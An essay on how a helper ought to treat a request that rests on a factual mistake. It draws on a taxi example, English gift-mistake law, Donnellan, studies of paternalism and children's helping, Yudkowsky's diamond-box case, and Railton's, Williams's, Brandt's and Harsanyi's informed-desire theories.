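# Serving the request a mistaken person made or the one they would make if informed

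## What a helper can be faithful to when a request rests on a mistake

Sometimes a client instructs a lawyer, a patient asks for a treatment, or a customer tells a bank to send money only because they believe something false, and the helper knows they are mistaken. The helper can then do what the person said, do what the person would have said if they had known the facts, or point out the mistake and let the person decide. Moral philosophers, philosophers of language, judges and developmental psychologists have each studied parts of this choice.

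Suppose a passenger gets into a taxi and asks for the north station, adding that she is catching the 6:10 to the coast. The driver knows that the 6:10 leaves from the south station, because he took someone there for the same train yesterday.

Her *request as made* is to go to the north station, which is what she said and meant, even though it rests on a mistake. Her belief that the train leaves from there is a *mistaken premise*, a false belief without which she would not have made the request. Her *informed request* is what she would ask for if somebody corrected that belief, presumably to go to the south station. If the driver tells her about the train, whatever she then chooses is her *decision after being told*. If he heads for the south station without telling her first, he is making a *silent substitution* of her informed request for the one she made.

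The informed request and the decision after being told will often be the same, so they are easy to confuse. But the driver can only estimate what she would ask for, and what she actually decides may surprise him. She may not believe him, she may have heard about a platform change that he has missed, or she may learn how far away the south station is and decide to go home.

### Would the request survive correction?

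The passenger probably has many false beliefs, most of which don't concern the driver. A false belief is a mistaken premise of her request if she would no longer make the request after a *single-fact correction*, which corrects that belief and changes nothing else about her. Suppose she also wrongly thinks that the north station is the older of the two buildings. She would still ask for the north station if she were corrected about its age, but not if she were corrected about the train, so only her belief about the train is a mistaken premise.

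The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the same effect in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wrote that a person may desire a fruit because they expect it to taste excellent, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases." The test for a mistaken premise requires correcting only that premise, whereas some later theories, called full-information accounts, identify a person's good with what they would want if fully informed and reasoning well.

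Suppose a friend is waiting at the north station to say goodbye to the passenger. If she would rather miss the train than miss the friend, she would still ask to go there after learning of her mistake. Her belief about the train is still false, but it is no longer a mistaken premise, because her request doesn't depend on it. If the train matters more to her, the request fails the test as before, though going to the south station now means missing her friend. She might also want to spend ten minutes at the north station and then rush across town to catch the train. The driver can't tell which of these is right from the timetable alone, because the answer depends on how much she cares about the friend and the train, and she knows that better than he does.

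English judges apply a similar "but for" question when someone wants to undo a gift, and they have had to decide what counts as a mistake. In Pitt v Holt (2013), the UK Supreme Court discussed the case of Lady Hood, who had the power to divide a family trust between her two daughters. The elder had received half the fund when she married in 1888. Lady Hood later gave the younger £8,600. Then, having forgotten the 1888 payment, she gave the elder £8,600 as well so that the two would be treated equally. A judge set aside that last gift because it produced the inequality she was trying to remove. The Supreme Court said that forgetting is not itself a mistake but can lead to one, either as a conscious false belief or as a tacit assumption. Mere ignorance is not enough to undo a gift, even if the giver would have acted differently with the knowledge. A wrong prediction about a future event is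 not normally enough either.

The court conceded that these lines can be hard to draw, and Goff and Jones, a leading textbook, on balance favoured counting ignorance too. Tacit assumptions clearly belong among mistaken premises. A passenger who has never thought about strikes still assumes that the trains are running. Whether pure ignorance belongs there matters less to a taxi driver than to a court, because the driver can speak before the car moves, while the court has to decide whether to take property back from someone who already has it. Misprediction falls outside the problem. If the 6:10 train breaks down an hour into the journey, the driver had no mistake to correct.

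### Wanting a means and wanting an end

The test works as it does because people want many things only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) separates intrinsic desires, for things a person wants at least partly for their own sake, from instrumental desires, for things wanted as a means. A desire can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's own sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

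The first passenger wants the north station only as a means of catching the train. Hume called this kind of willing "secondary" because it rests on the supposition that the action will bring about the desired result. Once the person discovers that it won't, they become indifferent to the action. The passenger with a friend to meet also wants the station as a means, but to two ends, and the mistake affects only one of them. A railway enthusiast who loves the north station's roof wants to be there for its own sake, and news about the 6:10 doesn't change that desire.

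This also explains why a request can fail the test while part of the wish behind it remains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of desire, a rational person's instrumental desire is stronger the more she wants the end and the more useful the means seems. Once the passenger is corrected, the north station no longer seems useful for catching the train. Any desire to go there for the friend or the roof remains, but the request survives only if that desire outweighs what she could get by going elsewhere.

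In ordinary speech, the first passenger did want to go to the north station. *Reasoning about want* explains that "Hannah wants it to stop raining" can be true on a dry day if Hannah believes that it is raining. The ordinary verdict seems less helpful in a case from the blog post *Theorizing about desire* (2008), where someone mistakes a plastic apple for a real one and feels tempted to eat it. Intuitively, they desire to eat it, but the post argues that if a theory of desire is meant to identify what would be good for a person, it should not count that desire at all.

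The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argue in *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) that a desire can come with a condition, and that if the condition fails, the desire is cancelled rather than satisfied or frustrated. Someone who wants an ice cream later, if they still feel like it, loses nothing by going without if the craving passes. Applied to the taxi, this suggests that a driver who goes south does not frustrate any desire of the first passenger's. But the post warns against applying the idea too widely. Someone who wants tea with sugar and finds no sugar has a frustrated desire. The test is whether going without is bad from that person's own point of view, and by that test the passenger with a friend at the north station does lose something.

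Even when the desire lapses completely, the request still stands. She made it to the driver, he has accepted the fare, and she expects to arrive at the north station, so what he owes her depends on more than her desires.

### Problems that resemble this one

If the passenger had said only "the station" in a city with two, her request would be ambiguous. All her beliefs might be true, and the driver would need to find out which station she meant before any question of a mistake could arise. If she had known that the train left from the south station and said "north" by accident, that would be a slip of the tongue. The request as made is the request as she said and *meant* it, so a driver who took her south would be obeying her.

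Weakness of will needs yet another response. Hume observed that people often knowingly act against their interest. A passenger may know where her train leaves from and that she ought to be on it, and still ask for a bar near the north station. She has no false belief for the driver to correct, so telling her about the train would be nagging.

Disagreement over values is harder to separate from factual error, because a helper who disapproves of a choice is easily tempted to call it a mistake. Gerald Dworkin illustrates the difference in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism* with two people about to jump from a window. One believes he will float gently to the ground, and the other thinks it important to be spontaneous. The first is wrong about a fact and would step back if that belief were corrected. The second may know everything the onlooker knows. Hume would say that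 even someone who prefers what they admit is their own lesser good has made no factual mistake, so they have no different, informed request for a helper to serve instead. An onlooker who stops the second jumper needs a justification other than correcting a mistake.

### When the order itself misdescribes what it is for

So far it has been clear what the passenger asked for, but a false belief can make it unclear what someone is requesting. In *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966), the philosopher Keith Donnellan considered the order "Bring me the book on the table" when there is no book on the table.

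In one version, the speaker has a particular book in mind and uses "the book on the table" to point it out, but the book is lying beside the table. The person who received the order can bring that book and ask whether it is the one the speaker meant, and it may well be. Donnellan calls this the *referential* use of a description. Any other words that picked out the same book would have worked as well. In the other version, somebody has told the speaker that a book is lying on a prize antique table where nothing should ever be put. The speaker has no particular book in mind and wants whatever is on that table removed. In this *attributive* use, being on the table is essential. If the table is bare, nobody can obey the order, and fetching a book from the floor would be absurd.

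The words are the same both times. Donnellan thought the difference lay in the speaker's intentions on the occasion, though he admitted he had only intuitions and no argument for this. So "just do what they said" may not specify any action until the helper knows what the speaker had in mind.

The survival test gives different results for the two orders. If the first speaker learns that the book is beside the table, she still wants it and only changes her wording. Her false belief affected how she described the book, not why she wanted it, so bringing it is plain obedience. The second speaker's false belief was a premise of her request, and she would have asked for nothing had she known the table was bare. The taxi passenger differs from both because "the north station" correctly names the place she means, and her mistake lies in her reason for going.

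Rewording a mistaken request doesn't help a helper work out what the person meant. P. F. Strawson had proposed something similar to rewording for statements. If someone says that the "United States Chamber of Deputies" contains representatives of two major parties, they have the name wrong, and Strawson held that listeners amend the statement to fit what they guess was intended, then judge the amended version. Donnellan objected that no single amended statement exists. Listeners could substitute "the United States Congress" or "the lower house of the United States Congress", and the speaker, being misinformed, might reject either. Listeners have to know what the speaker was referring to before they can amend the statement, and once they know that, they no longer need the amendment. Likewise, a helper who can identify the thing the person meant can bring it without rewording the instruction.

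Even a well-worded request leaves much unsaid. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, point out that spoiled milk would not satisfy someone's desire to drink milk. Similarly, a driver who stops at the north station's open entrance instead of its locked one is filling in the request he was given rather than replacing it.

### Paternalism, and why each answer has defenders

*Paternalism* is interference with a person without their consent, on the grounds that it will benefit them or protect them from harm. Soft paternalists allow it only when the person's choice is not properly voluntary, for instance because it rests on ignorance, while hard paternalists sometimes allow it even when the choice is informed.

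Silent substitution may be paternalistic. Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists withholding information that a person has a right to have among the clear cases of interference, and the driver who quietly goes south withholds the fact that would explain the route. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Daniel Groll (2012) describes a patient who needs a feeding tube but does not know it yet, so he has no view about the operation. A doctor who operates without telling him cannot escape the charge of paternalism by saying that she never went against his will. Guessing right may not be a full defence either. Groll imagines Sabina, who pays off her friend Ernest's debts without considering whether he would want her to. He does want it, but her attitude is still paternalistic. The silent driver is easier to defend than Sabina because he is trying to work out what his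 passenger would want, but he has still left her out of a decision that she could have made herself.

These worries lead some people to favour the request as made. Kantians, who hold that we must always respect the rational agency of others, object to taking a decision away from an adult even when the decision is mistaken. Derek Parfit, whom Groll quotes, wrote that in helping people to achieve their desires or aims "we respect these people's autonomy, and avoid paternalism." Helpers can be wrong about the facts, too, and a driver who goes where passengers tell him will at least never strand someone by relying on an outdated timetable. But Parfit's "desires or aims" covers both going to the north station and catching the train, and the driver cannot help with both.

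Defenders of the informed request put the requester's aim first. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will usually want the passenger to catch her train. The preference for aims over words also appears early in life. *When kids know better* (Martin and Olson, 2013) found that three-year-olds were less likely to hand an adult the object she asked for when it would not serve her purpose. They readily handed over useless objects when the task was to throw things in the trash.

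Yang and Liberman (2025), in *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping*, then asked what children expect of other helpers. They told 502 children, aged 3 to 12, stories in which Alex asks Taylor for a red or a blue cup without knowing that it has a hole in it. When Alex wanted to drink water, 48 of 71 children predicted that Taylor would hand over the other cup. When Alex only wanted to stop a ball from rolling away, which either cup could do, 31 of 74 predicted a switch, no different from chance. In a second study, Alex again wanted water, and the researchers described the two characters as classmates, friends or enemies. Of the 120 children who heard about enemies, 75 expected Taylor to give Alex the requested cup. Children apparently think an enemy would give people what they ask for while knowing it won't work and not telling them.

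This finding is a problem for the view that respect means doing as one is told, but it supports silent substitution less than it seems to. Alex asked for a cup by its colour, so Alex would see at once that Taylor had handed over the other one and could object. But the taxi passenger may notice nothing until she is outside the wrong station. The children in the story study also had to choose between two cups and could not choose to have Taylor mention the hole. In one of Martin and Olson's experiments, three-year-olds did warn an adult who was about to use an object unsuited to her goal.

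The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's version of soft paternalism recommends telling the person. When someone is not acting fully voluntarily, others may step in to provide information or point out a flaw in the reasoning, but they must respect any voluntary choice the person then makes. This is hard to fault in the taxi case. The driver needs only one sentence, the passenger is protected if the driver is the one who has the timetable wrong, and she can decide for herself between the friend and the train. The other two answers become serious alternatives when telling the person is burdensome or impossible, when the person doesn't believe the correction, or when they would rather not have heard it.

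## Fred asks for the wrong box

Fred faces two closed boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. He wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks a helper for box A. The helper knows the diamond is in box B. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) to introduce a proposal about what a very powerful AI should do for humanity as a whole.

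Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision* and says his *volition* is for box B. In this example, the decision is the request Fred made, and the volition is the request he would make if he knew where the diamond was. The informed Fred differs so little from the real one that, as Yudkowsky points out, people don't bother to imagine him and simply say "Fred wants box B."

### Six things the helper could do

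Yudkowsky lists six possible responses. The helper could advise Fred to ask for box B, or open both boxes and let him look. Both inform Fred, but opening the boxes is safer because he doesn't have to take the helper's word. If the helper simply hands him box B, it replaces the box he asked for without telling him.

The helper could also let Fred make his own mistake by giving him box A, as he asked. The purpose Yudkowsky mentions is to teach Fred to choose more carefully in future. A helper who keeps quiet for that purpose is obeying Fred for a paternalistic reason, although someone who thought the choice was Fred's business would hand over the same box.

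The helper could also quietly move the diamond from box B to box A, which doesn't fit any of the three answers. Fred then gets both the box he named and the diamond, because the helper has made his false belief true. He just doesn't learn that he guessed wrong, which might matter if he is about to bet on his next guess. Few helpers have this option. A taxi driver, for example, can't move a train to another station.

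The last response is to destroy box A with a flamethrower. This prevents Fred from getting the box he asked for but doesn't get him the diamond he wants. Fred believes the diamond was in box A, so he has no reason to ask for box B unless somebody explains his mistake.

### Four accounts of what goes wrong

Yudkowsky doesn't accept that all is well if Fred chose box A and got box A. He gives four ways of stating the problem:

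- Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A, and would have been happier opening box B.
- If Fred takes box A, he will predictably look back and wish he had taken box B. If he takes box B, he will be satisfied.
- Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond", and chose box A only because he guessed that it was that box.
- If Fred had known which box contained the diamond, he would have chosen box B.

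All four are true in the original story, but small changes to the story make them disagree.

Suppose box A contains a glass copy so good that Fred never discovers the difference. He feels no disappointment or regret, but he wanted the diamond and would have chosen box B if he had known. If only his feelings mattered, giving him the glass would be fine. Yudkowsky makes a related point in a later wiki page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, where he counts it as unhelpful to give vegetarians pepperoni pizza on the grounds that it would taste best to them.

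Now suppose box B contains both the diamond and a scorpion. If the helper corrects Fred only about the diamond, Fred chooses box B, gets stung, and wishes he had taken box A. A helper trying to spare Fred regret would therefore give him box A, while one following the choice he would make after that single correction would still give him box B. The obvious remedy is to tell Fred about the scorpion too, though philosophers who object to idealizing people's wishes ask where such corrections should stop.

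In another version, Fred has bet his brother that he can find the diamond unaided, and he would consider it cheating to use a tip. He wants the diamond and will be disappointed to find box A empty. But if someone told him where the diamond was, he would still stick to his original guess, and the game would be spoiled.

Finally, suppose Fred asks for box A because he likes the carving on its lid, and has never thought about diamonds. He would have chosen box B if he had known what was in it. But he wasn't trying to get the box with the diamond, and he has made no mistake about box A. So asking what he would have chosen with more knowledge doesn't separate a mistake from mere ignorance, a distinction the English courts try to draw when people want their gifts back.

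### Does he want box A or box B?

Fred would say he wants box A, and the helper might say Fred really wants box B. In *Two Ways to Want?* (2018), the philosopher Ethan Jerzak explains how both can sound right. He imagines himself in a shop, choosing between two wines for friends whose tastes he doesn't know. An onlooker who knows their tastes could say, "He doesn't know it, but he wants the Zinfandel." Jerzak calls this the *advisory* use of "wants", and contrasts it with the *predictive* use, which explains or predicts what a person does.

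The advisory use of "wants" combines the person's own aims with somebody else's information. Suppose the diamond is worth 1 to Fred and an empty box is worth 0, and he thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the diamond is in box A. By Fred's probabilities, box A has an expected value of 0.7 and box B of 0.3, so he wants box A. By the helper's probabilities, box A has an expected value of 0 and box B of 1, so Fred wants box B. Fred's values are the same in both calculations. Jerzak notes that this distinguishes the advisory "wants" from "ought". A friend who disapproves of Berlin might tell a traveller that she ought not to board the Berlin train, but the friend's disapproval wouldn't make it true that the traveller doesn't want to board it.

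Jerzak is drawn to the view that only the advisory use is literally true, which would mean Fred never wanted box A. Tomasz Zyglewicz disagrees in *Wanting is Not Expected Utility*. He describes Susan, who is waiting for a New York subway train and doesn't know the line is closed. A subway worker can say that she wants to take a cab. But if a colleague asks why Susan has been standing on an empty platform for fifteen minutes, the natural answer is that she wants to take the F train. On Jerzak's view that answer is false, even if Susan has said the same thing herself.

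Zyglewicz seems right about the subway. If so, Fred wants box A as well as box B, and "but he wants box B" can't settle what the helper should do. Besides, people mostly use the advisory "wants" when giving advice. In Jerzak's example, someone shouts "You don't want to get on that train!" to a traveller about to board the wrong one. The shout tells the traveller that she is making a mistake, and she can answer.

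### How far a helper should extrapolate

*Extrapolating* Fred's volition is Yudkowsky's term for working out what Fred would want if he knew more. He offers three rough, admittedly ad hoc measures of how hard this is in a given case.

*Distance* is how difficult it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance, they would need a long education or a lot of argument before the wish seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. In Yudkowsky's medium-distance example, Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people but really because Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's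 volition does not include the killing, but he does so by imagining that he can see inside Fred's mind, which no friend can do.

*Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Someone might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can predict today. Spread can be a problem even at a short distance. On Yudkowsky's wiki page, a friend asks for orange juice, and the helper finds only lemonade and brings that instead. The friend would easily understand the reasoning, but might have preferred water. Bringing the lemonade does little harm, because the friend can see it and turn it down.

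*Muddle* is inconsistency within a person's wishes, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. Yudkowsky describes a muddled Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant to find box A empty. This Fred has no clear informed request to serve. A helper can still act on some muddled wishes, though. If someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, Yudkowsky suggests offering all three at once and seeing which they pick, or letting them choose their own toppings and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

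It is often easier to know what someone would not want than what they would want. If the orange juice in the refrigerator is poisonous and the friend doesn't know, the helper can be confident that the friend wouldn't want it, but may have little idea what they would like instead. Yudkowsky's plan for an AI acting for humanity likewise proposed that distance and spread should weaken a "do this" much faster than a "don't do that". When spread and muddle grew too large, the AI was to stop guessing and either call a programmer or shut down. The equivalent for Fred's helper would be to keep both boxes and ask him.

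Yudkowsky says that friends should not extrapolate each other's wishes past the point where the other person would readily agree. He argues that people are too unreliable at guessing others' deeper wishes, and too inclined to meddle in others' lives "for their own good". If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents dealing with children.

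This limit leaves some room for giving Fred box B without telling him, since he would readily agree that he should have it. But he might agree about the box and still resent that nobody asked him. The helper is also just predicting that Fred would agree, and the simplest way to check is to tell him.

Yudkowsky does not apply the limit to a genie. He imagines one that warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, but grants it after Fred orders the genie to stop talking back. Yudkowsky writes that giving Fred such a genie would not be helping him, and he sees little moral difference between "murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet." The wishes a genie grants can kill, and both of Yudkowsky's reasons for restraining friends concern human failings, which a genie need not have.

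Neither difference is unique to genies. A pharmacist can also hand over something lethal, and a genie may be a worse judge of Fred's wishes than his friends. Yudkowsky accepts something close to the second point, since he says elsewhere in the essay that we should trust nothing until we see that it works better than we do. The exception therefore seems to depend on how much harm the request could do and how reliable the helper has proved.

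### A rough calculation

A toy model with illustrative numbers can show how these considerations trade off. An outcome scores 1 if Fred gets the box he would want if informed and 0 if he doesn't, minus any penalties. Let *q* be the probability that an informed Fred would want box B, *s* the penalty for overriding him unasked, *c* the penalty for telling him the truth, and *u* the chance that he hears the truth and still acts on his error.

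Obeying Fred scores 1 − *q*, because it succeeds only if he would want box A anyway. Silent substitution scores *q* − *s*. Telling him scores 1 − *c* − *u*. With *s* at 0.1 and *u* at 0, the results are:

| | Obey | Substitute silently | Tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.95, *c* = 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| *q* = 0.95, *c* = 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| *q* = 0.6, *c* = 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

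Telling Fred is clearly better than silent substitution when it takes one sentence. Silent substitution is better when the helper is nearly sure what Fred wants and telling him is difficult, perhaps because he is hard to reach and the boxes are about to leave. If the helper is only 60 percent sure, telling him is still better with a penalty of 0.3, scoring 0.70 against 0.50 for substitution.

In general, telling Fred beats silent substitution when *c* + *u* is less than (1 − *q*) + *s*. The helper should accept more trouble to reach Fred when it is less sure what he wants, or when he would mind more about being overridden. Silent substitution beats obeying only when *q* is above (1 + *s*)/2, which is 0.55 here, so a suspicion that Fred would prefer box B isn't enough to justify switching.

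Economists have measured something like *s*. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. The average participant would give up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to keep control. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found that a large majority of subjects valued the right to decide beyond any practical benefit it brought.

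*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) reports an experiment closer to Fred's case. On each trial, participants either tried to pick the better of two shapes, with £10 at stake, or paid a computer adviser to pick for them. The screen showed the adviser's success rate and fee. Their own picks were no better than chance, yet they kept the choice on about 47 percent of the trials where delegating would have gained them more, and on 48 percent of those where it would have lost them less. They made the opposite error, delegating when they should have kept the choice, only about 5 percent of the time. Overconfidence did not explain the difference.

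These results make 0.1 a reasonable value for *s*, but the participants knew they had a choice that they could give up. If Fred never learns that the helper switched the boxes, he may feel no loss. Anyone who still counts *s* against the helper in that case is making a moral claim that these experiments can't test.

The model also assumes the helper is right about the diamond. If the helper is wrong, Fred may believe the bad advice and give up the box he should have kept. Opening both boxes avoids that danger.

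Subtracting *u* is more controversial. Suppose *q* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.02, but there is a 20 percent chance that Fred hears the truth, doesn't believe it, and takes box A. Telling him then scores 0.78, while silent substitution scores 0.85. Some people would reject this result because they think a decision made after being told has authority even when it is wrong. On their view, Fred's stubbornness isn't the helper's failure, so *u* drops out and telling scores 0.98 again. Yudkowsky's rule for friends fits this view, but in his genie example Fred's persistence is a reason not to obey. The disagreement matters little when the worst outcome is an empty box, but a good deal to a lawyer whose client hears the advice and repeats the instruction.

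## A dehydrated traveller wants milk, and theories of informed desire

Fred seems obviously better off with a diamond than with an empty box. Full-information accounts explain this by what Fred would want if he were fully informed. A helper who accepted such an account might think it also settles what to do about a mistaken request.

In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) illustrated his version with Lonnie, a miserable traveller abroad. Lonnie craves a tall glass of milk, something familiar that he hopes will settle his stomach. He is homesick but also dehydrated, which is common among tourists and hard to detect by introspection. In the story, milk would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Plenty of clear fluids would soon improve his condition and even help with the homesickness, though he would find them distasteful.

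Railton then imagines *Lonnie-Plus*, who is Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and surroundings, and no faults in his reasoning about means and ends. Lonnie-Plus knows what the milk would do, how little Lonnie would enjoy the alternatives, and what will happen if the dehydration continues. Knowing this, he might want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead, in which case clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

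Turning Lonnie into Lonnie-Plus is a far bigger change than telling Fred where the diamond is. Railton suggests that we might do it by correcting a few beliefs at a time, provided that the order of the corrections doesn't affect the result, a condition he calls "a big 'if'".

Railton asks Lonnie-Plus to imagine being back in Lonnie's place, ill and ignorant, and to say what he would want himself to want there. He doesn't ask what Lonnie-Plus would like for himself now, because becoming so well informed could change a person's wants in ways unrelated to Lonnie's good. For example, Lonnie-Plus has no wish to learn anything more because he already knows everything, but Lonnie might still benefit from a leaflet about dehydration. Railton admits that Lonnie-Plus may be unable to set his improved state aside entirely. Ordinary surveys have a similar problem, because asking people about their preferences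 can change the preferences they report.

According to Railton, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make the clear liquids good for him. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would reach his opinion, but the opinion itself doesn't make the liquids good. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to someone who knows all the relevant physics and judges that a uranium sample has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The physics explains that judgement, rather than the other way round.

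Lonnie can also come to want the right drink without any advice. Later in the story, he drinks the milk, feels worse, notices a 7-Up sign in a shop window, and downs several lukewarm bottles because they remind him of home. The next morning he feels much better. After drinking more lime soda on further trips, he develops a liking for clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without ever learning why they help.

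### The man who mistakes petrol for gin

Bernard Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

Williams concludes that the man only thinks he has a reason to drink the petrol, because it is very odd to say that someone has a reason to drink petrol. The argument for saying that he does have a reason is that, if he drank it, we could explain why by mentioning what he wanted and believed, and the explanation would take the same form if his belief were true. Williams adds that the man would still be acting rationally relative to his false belief.

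On Williams's view, people's reasons depend on their existing motivations, which include loyalties and projects as well as desires. But he excludes any apparent reason that depends on a false belief. The man wants to drink what is in the bottle only because he is mistaken about what it contains. His desire for gin doesn't depend on a mistake, but he is wrong to think that this drink will satisfy it. Neither desire gives him a reason to drink from the bottle.

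Lonnie's craving is harder to assess because it involves more than one desire. He wants milk partly to settle his stomach, and since milk won't do that, this desire gives him no reason to drink it. But he also wants the taste of something familiar. That desire needn't rest on a mistake, and milk would satisfy it, so by the same test he has some reason to drink the milk. Williams can accept this, because a person can have a reason to do one thing and a stronger reason to do another.

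Lonnie's wish to feel better also gives him a reason to drink water, although he doesn't know it. Williams accepts that a person can have such a reason when the missing fact is closely and immediately relevant to what they are doing. If the connection is more remote, we would normally say only that the person *would* have a reason if they knew.

Someone may not want what he needs even when he has no false beliefs to correct. Suppose a man needs medicine but has no interest in his health, and sound reasoning from what he does care about would not give him one. Williams says the man has no reason to take the medicine if he isn't making a factual mistake. Williams thinks we seldom believe we have met such a person, because we usually suspect that at some level they must want to be well.

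### Four ways to correct a desire

Williams was explaining people's reasons, whereas Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi and Railton each proposed a way of correcting desires so that they could serve as a guide to what is good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, offers a simple rationale for such corrections: informed desires respond to what an option would really be like. To learn which ice cream someone likes best for its own taste, a careful tester would have them cleanse their palate between flavours and would vary the order, in case toothpaste spoiled the first one.

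The Victorian philosopher Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, started from Thomas Hobbes's claim that people call good whatever they desire. He objected that a thing we desire may disappoint us when we get it, and gave the example of an apple that turns out to be "mere dust and ashes in the eating". He therefore considered what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. The emotional part matters because people can foresee bad effects without feeling them in advance, as when they drink champagne that they know will disagree with them.

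If the local milk tastes nothing like the milk at home, Lonnie would stop wanting it once he accurately foresaw what drinking it would be like. If it tastes exactly as he imagines, it may be good as far as the drinking goes, but he still has to consider what it will do to his stomach. Sidgwick proposed that a person's good on the whole is what they would want now if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to them. Lonnie would have to imagine the stomach trouble as vividly as the first mouthful, and imagine drinking water and its effects just as vividly. The test is his own present desire, adjusted to this better forecast, rather than whether he later regrets the milk, because a bad choice can change people until they no longer want anything better. Sidgwick found this account intelligible but preferred to say that a person's good is what they would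 desire if their desires were in harmony with reason.

For Brandt, the desires that count are those a person would have after *cognitive psychotherapy*, a procedure Sennett describes in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. The person confronts the relevant information repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times. Nobody may influence them with prestige, value-laden language, rewards, punishments or relaxation exercises, so that only facts and logic can change the desire. A desire is rational if it would survive this procedure or if the procedure would produce it, and irrational if it would not survive.

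Brandt meant the available facts, which may include some the person hasn't noticed. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* explains that Brandt called something *objectively* rational if it takes account of all the available and relevant information, and *subjectively* rational if it takes account of the beliefs the person's evidence supports at the time. If nothing Lonnie has noticed points to dehydration, ordering milk may be subjectively rational even though it is objectively irrational.

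In an abstract printed in Fehige and Wessels's collection *Preferences* (1998), Brandt listed seven defects that can expose a preference to criticism. Besides false or unjustified beliefs, they include overlooking unpleasant facts about the thing wanted, being influenced by a temporary motivational state, and generalizing from abnormal cases. Lonnie's desire for milk could have all of these defects. He has overlooked what milk will do to him, he is homesick, and he may be generalizing from an unusual childhood illness that milk did soothe.

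Once Lonnie takes in the facts, he should stop hoping that milk will settle his stomach, but he might still long for milk itself. Brandt accepted that a desire learned firmly enough in early life could resist the treatment, and he classed such desires as rational. Sennett considers this a serious mistake, because an alcoholic's desire to drink could then be rational even after he had lost his job and his family because of it. The result is less troubling for Lonnie, because his craving could survive the treatment and still be weaker than his wish to stop feeling ill.

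In an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), the economist Harsanyi distinguished *manifest* preferences, which show in people's behaviour, from *true* preferences. A person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. On this view, Lonnie's order might need correcting for his misery as well as his ignorance. But Harsanyi insisted that a person's own preferences, suitably corrected, are the final test of what is good for them. If Lonnie's true preference were for milk, a doctor who disagreed couldn't overrule it.

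Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives a case close to Lonnie's. Ron has pneumonia, and medicine A would be best for him. He prefers medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment, when it would be quite ineffective. His informed preference is for A. Ron presumably wants B only for what he thinks it will do, so correcting that belief is enough to change his preference. Lonnie, who likes milk, could hear all the facts and still want it. Harsanyi would have to respect that if it were Lonnie's considered judgement, since he says we should respect patients' considered judgements about painkillers. He mentions Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he preferred to think clearly, even in torment.

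Sidgwick, Brandt and Harsanyi all look at what the person would want after the correction. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, uses an example from the philosopher James Griffin to show how this can go wrong. Griffin might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but he hasn't acquired the taste, so giving him some now wouldn't benefit him. Similarly, an improved Lonnie might be calm and no longer homesick, and so see little point in a comforting drink. Railton's Lonnie-Plus instead chooses for the Lonnie who is still homesick, and might well pick 7-Up over plain water because Lonnie will like it and drink more of it.

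Heathwood also defends a theory that leaves people's actual desires uncorrected. He imagines craving a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed an allergy to cherries. Eating it is good in itself for him, he argues, but bad overall because the illness will frustrate many of his other desires. On this view, the milk satisfies one of Lonnie's desires but frustrates several others, and we don't need to imagine Lonnie-Plus to see that. The dispute continues, and recent critics of Railton include Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

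### What the waiter owes Lonnie

Suppose Lonnie orders milk in a café, and the waiter knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and how milk will affect him. If Lonnie cares more about recovering than about the taste of home, all these theories imply that a clear drink would be better for him. But it may not follow that the waiter should bring him one.

That conclusion needs a further premise, perhaps that waiters ought to give customers whatever is best for them. That premise is hard to believe. Lonnie-Plus might also want Lonnie to ring his sister and cut the trip short, but a waiter who somehow knew this could keep out of it without failing at his job. The waiter also owes Lonnie some things that will do him no good. He must give Lonnie his change even if Lonnie will spend it on cigarettes.

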